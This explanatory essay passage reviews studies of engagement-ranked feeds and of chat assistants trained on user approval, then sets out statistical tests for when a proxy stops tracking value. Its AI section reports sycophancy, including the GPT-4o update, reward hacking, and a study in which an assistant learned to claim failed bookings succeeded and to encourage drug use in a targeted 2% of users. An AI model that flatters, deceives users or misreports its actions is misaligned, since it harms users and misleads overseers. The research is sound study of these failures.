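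Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations have a moderating effect, if any. The experiment shows that a heavy partisan who blindly followed YouTube's suggestions would watch more moderate videos. But the real viewing histories presumably included recommended videos, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the viewers' tastes.

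Real people also choose among suggestions. Suppose one of the 30 videos in each sidebar is far-right and a viewer always clicks on it. Everything the viewer watches is then a far-right video that the recommender suggested, but an account that clicks at random would mostly get moderate videos.

The audits also cover different versions of YouTube. In 2019 the company changed its algorithm, which it said cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. The comments Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced date from 2018 or earlier, before those changes, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their accounts in early 2023. Nobody outside the company can rebuild the old system to test it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reported experiments in which brief exposure to recommendations designed to create a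 filter bubble had little effect on polarization. Those experiments don't show what years of exposure would do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The YouTube audits measure how partisan videos are, but not whether viewers were glad to see them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users about this in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed before the person could see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

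Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and participants said those tweets made them feel angrier. Participants still rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), gives the underlying percentages for political tweets.

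| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | 52% | 62% |
| Far left | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Moderate | 41.3% | 33.9% |
| Far right | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Reader wants tweets like it | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Reader doesn't want tweets like it | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The ranking system increased the share of tweets that readers placed at either political extreme to 18.1%, from 12.3% among tweets from the accounts they chose to follow. Readers still wanted most of the political tweets that the system selected.

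The extra extreme tweets in Twitter's ranked feed came disproportionately from the other side. For left-leaning participants, the far-right share of political tweets rose from 2.3% to 6.2%, while the far-left share rose only from 9.8% to 11.4%. For right-leaning participants, the far-left share doubled from 4.1% to 8.2%. This pattern differs from a common account of radicalization, in which people see increasingly extreme versions of their own views. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading tweets from the ranked feed.

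Optimizing for engagement may not explain all of the difference between Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a far larger increase than for any other account. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation was true, part of the difference came from a decision by the company.

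Milli and colleagues also tested a feed ordered by users' own ratings, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, and fewer of them expressed hostility towards political opponents. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before.

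A feed built this way could satisfy people while showing them less disagreement. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions chose from only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find more tweets from the other side that are civil and that people would be happy to see.

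### Replies and personal values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's ranking with what people say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to identify which of these values each post expressed, then checked which posts from the accounts a person followed were more likely to appear in that person's ranked feed.

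People tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the ranking algorithm favored correlated negatively with people's own values, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so it's unclear whether the ranking worked against Republicans' values.

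Replies are a possible explanation. Participants tended to like and repost posts that expressed their own values, but the correlation between replies and those values was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies made up 6.8% of the actions people took on posts, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would have contributed about two thirds of the total score if all other actions had counted as likes. A Democrat who often replied to conservative posts to argue with them could therefore have been shown more of them, and replied again.

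The study is observational and didn't test this loop. Its data on participants' own actions are also limited to 961 labeled actions by 149 people, so a 6.8% share would be only about 65 replies. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that the party difference might arise because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats engage more with posts they disagree with. X's former head of product said the company had since changed how it weights replies.

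A recommendation that doesn't match a person's values also isn't necessarily a bad one. A person who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists think, and may enjoy arguing with them. Milli and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they asked people directly whether they wanted to see each tweet.

### Experiments on political attitudes

If ranked feeds make people more extreme, switching them off might make people more moderate. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. They detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes, although the political content users saw changed substantially and their engagement fell (summarized in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). A companion study found that reshares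 increased the amount of political news people saw without detectably changing their opinions.

The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram also contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feeds did. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it isn't neutral, because it orders posts from followed accounts only by time and doesn't push down those that a ranking system would have demoted for poor quality.

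The experiment lasted at most three months and, like the companies' own tests of chronological feeds, couldn't measure effects on creators. Participants had also been using ranked feeds for years, and switching the ranking off may not undo its earlier effects.

Gauthier and colleagues tested that last possibility on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

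Switching ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party identification or affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other.

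The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. The ranked feed contained a larger share of posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organizations. Some people who were new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. They would have kept seeing those activists after returning to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts. People who had used the ranked feed for years already followed accounts they had found through it, so switching it off changed less.

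This makes it harder to separate demand from amplification. A researcher who recorded only subscriptions and follows would count the new conservative accounts as the users' own choice, although the experiment shows that the ranked feed caused some of those follows. Recommendations could also have caused some of the YouTube viewers' subscriptions to extreme channels.

The estimated effect of turning ranking on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who turn ranking off may also differ in ways a survey doesn't capture.

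A conservative shift also isn't necessarily a shift towards the extreme. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes such changes as a possible by-product of selecting for engagement. On that view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and similar ranking could push people in another direction elsewhere. The experiment can't rule out that X's owner preferred the content the algorithm promoted.

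### Is there a break in the tail?

Milli and colleagues come closest to measuring how engagement relates to value at the top of a ranking. The first ten tweets in a ranked feed are its highest-scoring ones, while the chronological feed gives a rough sample of ordinary tweets from followed accounts. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated political tweets 0.52 on average in the chronological feed and 0.465 in the ranked one. These two averages don't show how value changes as scores rise from ordinary tweets to the top-ranked ones.

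Suppose 50% of the political tweets in a chronological feed have low ranking scores, 40% have medium scores and 10% have high scores, while every tweet in the ranked feed has a high score. The table gives two sets of ratings that would produce the averages in the study.

| Ranking score | Steady decline | Rise, then fall |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Middling | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.465 | 0.465 |
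| Average in the chronological feed | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average in the ranked feed | 0.465 | 0.465 |

If the value of political tweets rose with engagement and then fell, that would be an extremal failure, whereas a steady decline would mean that engagement was a bad proxy for value at every level.

The preprint also compares tweets by position within the top ten and finds no significant difference in ratings between higher and lower positions. This is weak evidence against a break between score and value, because ten tweets that all ranked above thousands of others probably have similar scores. To see how ratings change with score, researchers would need ratings of tweets that the system ranked hundreds or thousands of positions lower.

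People preferred the ranked feed overall but not its political tweets, so engagement must have matched their preferences better for the other tweets. As with clickbait, one class of items may account for much of the problem, and changing how a platform ranks political posts might fix it without making the rest of the ranking worse.

In the YouTube experiment with real viewing histories, the first video in the sidebar was less partisan, on average, than a random video from the same sidebar. This is some evidence against the idea that YouTube gave its highest scores to the most extreme videos, at least in 2023, but it doesn't show which videos viewers valued.

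Averages across whole feeds can also hide the effect of a few posts. In another independent experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers moved only posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This changed affective polarization, although switching between whole feeds had not. But the researchers chose those posts for their content, so the result doesn't show whether posts with higher ranking scores did more harm.

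## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which can show only existing posts, a chat assistant writes its own answers, so training it on approval can produce kinds of answers that nobody has rated before.

### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, has four steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or users give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
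2. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgments.
3. The assistant writes several answers to a new prompt, and the reward model scores them.
4. A training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with other prompts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula for the second step. If answer A scores r and answer B scores s, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

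P = 1 / (1 + exp(s − r))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means 95%. Developers usually also subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the model it started as.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

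OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

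Before launch, the update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. The company launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

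By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two answers users prefer. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged its feed by the same points it used to rank posts. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

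### Extremal failure or a change in the mix?

The update may have been an extremal failure, in which a little warmth improves an answer but, beyond some point, more warmth makes it worse while still winning approval. Or thumbs ratings may always have rewarded flattery too much, at every level of flattery, and OpenAI's other signals outweighed them until the mix of signals changed.

A small change in the weights on the reward signals can have a large effect. Suppose each unit of flattery raises the thumbs signal by 1 and lowers the primary signal by 2. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, each unit of flattery changes the total reward by w − 2(1 − w), or 3w − 2. When w is 60%, each unit lowers the total reward by 0.2, and training suppresses flattery. When w is 70%, each unit raises the total reward by 0.1, and training adds as much flattery as other constraints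 allow. In this example, the relation between thumbs ratings and value is equally bad at every level.

OpenAI's explanation is closer to a change in the mix, and its remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong suggests the ratings were informative for ordinary answers. But both failures could have happened together. Once flattery was rewarded, training would have moved the model towards very flattering answers, for which a thumbs-up may be an even worse guide to quality.

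OpenAI could test whether the failure was extremal by asking experts to judge answers with a wide range of predicted thumbs scores, including some from the withdrawn model, without showing them the scores. If quality rose with the score and then fell among answers of the same type, the failure would be extremal. If flattering answers were worse than their scores suggested throughout the range, the ratings would have a constant bias. OpenAI could also retrain the model with the thumbs signal included and the primary signal at its old strength, to measure how much weakening the primary signal mattered. OpenAI's two accounts report no results from either test.

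### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the best-known controlled evidence of a rise and fall. In it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

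They applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R follows these curves:

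Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)  
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how much optimization helps at first, and β determines how strongly the gains fade. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert n into distance. If we take α as 1 and β as 0.25 for illustration, the best of 10 answers has a gold score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The researchers chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran an experiment up to n = 60,000.

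Larger proxy models and more training data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Making the assistant larger hardly changed where the gold score peaked. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, regressional Goodhart explains why α falls short of the proxy's own rise, and extremal Goodhart explains most of β. New ratings should reduce only the extremal part. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds of reinforcement learning, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. The paper considered adversarial Goodhart, where the assistant actively manipulates the proxy, unlikely because the models of 2022 were too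 weak for it, but warned that the curves might break down for more capable models.

These experiments also don't model the difference between what raters choose and what is good for them. That difference matters for GPT-4o because users in the A/B test apparently liked the new answers. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly could still have rewarded flattery.

### What light tails rule out

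The theorems discussed earlier show that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can produce a similar rise and fall. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. If errors are independent of quality, light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors, so rare, enormous errors are probably not the main danger on ordinary prompts.

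To study that danger anyway, Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each reward to a high power while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 2 becomes 256, so the answers keep their order but the best ones count for far more. Under the usual KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. A different penalty, which more heavily penalizes large increases in any one answer's probability, largely prevented the collapse.

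Heavy tails can also appear during training. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for high-scoring sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Such attacks can produce nonsense that receives excellent scores from a reward model. With the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavy upper tail, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. Light tails on ordinary answers are therefore little evidence about the answers that a search for high scores will find. They also don't protect against a reward model that consistently scores flattery higher, since a consistent bias doesn't require extreme errors.

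### Do reward models prefer agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the rest. As with clickbait, much of the problem comes from one class of cases, in which the proxy is higher for worse outputs even under weak selection.

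But Shapira and colleagues also prove that the direction can reverse under strong optimization if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards. For example, half of a model's answers to some prompt might correct the user and always score 1. The other half might agree with the user, with 99% of these scoring 0 and 1% scoring 10. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer agrees with the user's mistake.

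| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is sycophantic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A developer who tested only the best of 10 would conclude that the reward model eliminates sycophancy. This is an extremal failure because higher scores indicate honesty up to a score of 1, but a score of 10 indicates flattery.

Human ratings may be less to blame than this suggests. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. In the crowdworker dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user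 was right and agreement was appropriate, but it also reached 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claims, the international raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on criteria that emphasized the value and another on criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often on average than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was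 2.95 points. The criteria were faulty from the start, and more training made the models follow them more closely. The researchers had picked these values as likely to encourage sycophancy; 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

Thumbs ratings come from the person in the conversation, so an assistant can learn what earns good ratings from particular kinds of people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of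 the trip.

In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use to an assistant acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If approval among that 2% rose from 50% to 100%, a developer watching the average would see it improve by only one percentage point.

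Williams and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, with mixed results. They added standard safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

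The experiments used simulated ratings that were deliberately easy to exploit, so they show what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often real users give them. They also suggest a different kind of failure from the one in the overoptimization curves. An assistant that lies to get a good rating is manipulating the proxy it is trained on, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* would class as adversarial Goodhart.

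### Ratings in real conversations

Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, has studied how real users rate conversations that might harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for three kinds of risk: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations. The most common cause was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed.

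They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had apparently acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it.

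This fits the view that immediate approval misses harms people haven't noticed. The low ratings after regretted actions are weaker evidence, because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. People who rate conversations are also self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less validating answer. Approval may not predict later benefits either. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials from 2025 on sustained interaction with AI, and neither found clear long-term benefits for well-being.

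The reward signal used in training may be better than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 risky prompts. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. This is somewhat reassuring, but choosing from 32 answers applies weak selection pressure compared with choosing from the 60,000 in OpenAI's experiment.

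Thumbs ratings can't show whether approval stops tracking value at its extremes, because each rating has only two values. Extremes appear when a reward model turns many ratings into a score and the assistant is trained to maximize it. Sharma and colleagues compared risky conversations with the average but didn't plot harm against the reward model's score.

### Testing for flattery before release

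After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. Sharma and colleagues report that several leading developers now run structured evaluations before release for harmful side effects of talking to chatbots.

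A useful test has to distinguish flattery from justified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one with 3,298 messages from fictional users, each labeled with the status of the user's claim, such as false or disputed. A language model grades whether the assistant challenged the claim when it should have. Across fourteen models from several companies, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

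Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points (7 on average). Tests on conversations with no user information could therefore miss much of the sycophancy that appears once an assistant has a memory of the user. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Many tests measure sycophancy by counting how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees, which can be misleading. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how strongly the user's opinion sways the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the initial stage changes the firmness far more than the sway, so a model can appear more or less sycophantic while giving users' opinions about the same weight.

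General tests can also miss harm aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on the model that had learned to target 2% of its users, and it scored no worse than before training. They recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

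## Telling a change of regime from noise

Much of the evidence so far shows that some high-scoring items are poor, but not how value changes as the score rises. Analysts often try to fill this gap by measuring the correlation between the proxy and the goal. If it has fallen, they conclude that the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

### A falling correlation

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, turn this idea into a warning signal called the Goodhart Divergence Metric. It is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a rolling window of recent answers (128 in their experiment). They expect it to be near 1 when the proxy works and to drift towards zero or below when the proxy has failed.

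The test used an open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. The true reward, which was recorded but not used in training, was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, and the metric hovered near zero during training.

The model did get worse, but the metric is poor evidence of why. Answers were capped at 256 tokens, and by the end of training most reached that limit. Judging by the paper's confidence intervals, the spread of answer lengths shrank by about 60%. If length had been the whole proxy and its correlation with quality had been 0.71, range restriction would have cut the correlation to 0.36, even if each extra word still added as much quality as before. The spread of the full proxy may have shrunk less, because the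 numbers of citations and jargon terms became more varied.

The true reward lost much of its spread too, since 89% of the trained model's test answers contained no verdict in the required format. A correlation near 1 was also never possible. If half of the answers are right, half are wrong and the proxy is normally distributed, the correlation can't exceed 0.80, even when every right answer outscores every wrong one. The correlation also stayed near zero rather than falling to it, which suggests that this proxy was a poor guide to correctness all along.

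There may still have been a break at the 256-token length limit. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, so an answer that reached the limit could be cut off before giving one. Extra length would then do little harm until an answer reached the limit, and a great deal after that. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet distinguish this explanation from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They suggest retesting the trained model with a higher limit, which would be stronger evidence than any correlation because it moves the suspected boundary.

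### Averages and slopes

A better procedure looks at the average goal at each level of the proxy:

1. Plot the average goal against the proxy, with a margin of error at each point.
2. Compare the slope among top-scoring cases with the slope elsewhere.
3. Test whether a bent line fits better than a straight one, using data that played no part in choosing the bend.
4. Check whether the top-scoring cases are worse than the average case.
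5. Where possible, assign users at random to different levels of optimization pressure and measure the goal at each level.

With millions of cases, the points in an ordinary scatter plot overlap so much that they hide any pattern. A binned plot sorts the cases by score, divides them into groups of equal size and shows the average value of the goal in each group as one dot. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) gives methods for choosing the number of groups, drawing confidence bands and testing whether the underlying relation is straight or always rising. The bands matter because datasets with very different amounts of scatter can produce identical dots.

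Analysts often use 10 or 20 bins out of habit, which can hide a break in the tail. In the earlier example of a social network where value declines above a score of 3, average value is 0.74 in the ninth of ten bins and 1.11 in the tenth, so the plot still rises. Within the tenth bin, average value is 1.15 for posts between the 90th and 99th percentiles but only 0.73 for the top 1%.

Slopes are more reliable than correlations here, as the same example shows.

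| | Correlation, all posts | Correlation, top 1% | Slope, all posts | Slope, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regime change above 3 | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.47 | −1.00 |

With normal noise, range restriction cuts the correlation by more than half but leaves the slope unchanged.

Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, give the conditions under which selection changes neither the slope of the line relating the goal to the proxy nor the scatter around it. The goal must rise in a straight line with the proxy, with equal scatter at every level, and selection must depend on the proxy alone. They also cite earlier work suggesting that such lines quite commonly flatten at extreme scores. A somewhat lower slope at the top is therefore not surprising, and it does much less damage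 than a negative one.

Estimating a slope takes a lot of data, however. With only ten posts from the top 1%, the standard error of the slope in the normal-noise example is about 0.5, as large as the slope. An analyst could easily see a flat or falling line even when the regime hasn't changed.

### Testing for a bend

An analyst who suspects that value rises and then falls might fit a quadratic curve, y = ax + bx², and check whether b is negative. Simonsohn (2017) shows in *Two-lines* that this test can find a reversal where none exists. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the minutes people spend watching, and watch times are spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes. Satisfaction never falls, but the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 80 minutes and then declines. Simonsohn found that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can report a false reversal in a logarithmic curve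 every time.

The two-lines test estimates one slope for low scores and another for high scores. It finds a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. The lines don't have to fit the data closely, because each only measures the average slope in its region. The test must also allow a gap between the lines at the breakpoint, since forcing them to join can produce many false positives.

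Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure chooses the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker of the two lines, even though this weakens the stronger one. After he published the test, a reader found a case where it gave false positives about 20% of the time because one part of the data was noisier than the other. Standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed the problem. Analysts should use these standard errors for ranking data too, because people may disagree more about a post that provokes thousands of comments than about a holiday photo.

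A relation that weakens without reversing would fail the two-lines test but could still be a change of regime. To look for one, an analyst can split the survey answers at random into two halves, using the first to find the breakpoint where a bent line fits best and the second to test whether the slope changes there. Using the same answers for both steps would exaggerate the bend, because a few of the many possible breakpoints will fit the noise well.

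### Ruling out noise alone

As the earlier proof showed, independent noise can't make the posts above a cutoff worse, on average, than posts in general. If the top 1% are clearly worse than the average post, either the errors depend on value or the relation between score and value has changed. Facebook's finding about its most widely seen posts suggests this, though only for reach. But a top group can lie beyond a break and still beat the average, as the top 1% do in the example with a break at 3.

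Heavy-tailed noise is harder to rule out because it also makes value rise and then fall. Measuring the score a second time can help. A news site could calculate each headline's click rate from a random half of the people who saw it, pick the headlines with the highest rates, and look up their rates in the other half. If the rates drop back to ordinary levels in the second half, the high rates in the first were mostly luck. But if those headlines keep their high click rates and still disappoint readers, luck doesn't explain the disappointment.

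Errors also cause trouble when the proxy and the goal are measured on the same people, as *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes. If one group in an experiment happens to contain keener users, both its short-run clicks and its long-run activity will be high. An analyst who compares many such experiments will then find a strong relation between the two metrics, even if none of the tested changes had any effect. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment at random and measure one metric on each part. The news site could likewise take click rates from some readers and satisfaction ratings from others.

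### How many survey answers it takes

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks. If a platform collects 1,000 answers spread evenly over what people see, only 10 are about the top 1% of items by score. The standard error of the average of those 10 is about 0.32 times the standard deviation of answers at a given score, so a fall in satisfaction would have to be very large to stand out from the noise.

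Suppose the platform wants to detect a shortfall of 0.2 standard deviations, meaning that the top 1% are worse by that much than a straight line predicts. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shortfall, the number of answers it needs from the top 1% is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² = 196

Sampling evenly would take about 20,000 answers in total to yield that many. Oversampling high-scoring items would take far fewer, with the answers about those items then given less weight in overall averages.

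That calculation treats the line as known, but the platform has to estimate it from ordinary items and extend it to the top, which adds error. If it collected 1,000 answers, 200 of them from the top 1%, it would detect the shortfall only about 35% of the time. The smallest sample that would raise this to 80% has roughly 780 answers from the top 1% and 2,300 from everything else. Spreading the answers evenly would require over 21,000.

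The answers also have to cover enough different items. A few viral posts can account for most of what people see in the tail, and two people who rate the same post tend to agree. If 200 answers are split evenly among 10 posts, and the correlation between two answers about the same post is 0.1, they give about as much information as one answer each about 69 different posts.

### Samples and surveys that imitate a break

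A large sample can still give the wrong curve. The most serious problem is the selection effect that Cunningham and colleagues warn about. Ranking a feed by both engagement and quality can make the two look negatively related when they aren't.

Comparing slopes doesn't solve this problem, because selection no longer depends on the proxy alone. Suppose engagement and quality are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and a feed shows the top 10% of posts by their sum. Among the posts shown, the correlation between engagement and quality is −0.71, and so is the slope.

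Showing some items at random removes this bias. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes a two-week experiment in which the Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds without telling them. The app recorded 12 kinds of feedback, including clicks, viewing time and whether people saved a video as a favorite. Researchers can use these data to study how one kind of engagement relates to another without the distortion of ranking, but they would still need a survey to measure value.

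*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a Yahoo dataset in which 5,400 users each rated ten randomly selected items. Only about 540 of those 54,000 ratings would be for items in the top 1% by ranking score. A platform could collect more ratings of top-scoring items by choosing items at random within each range of scores and ignoring every other term in its ranking formula.

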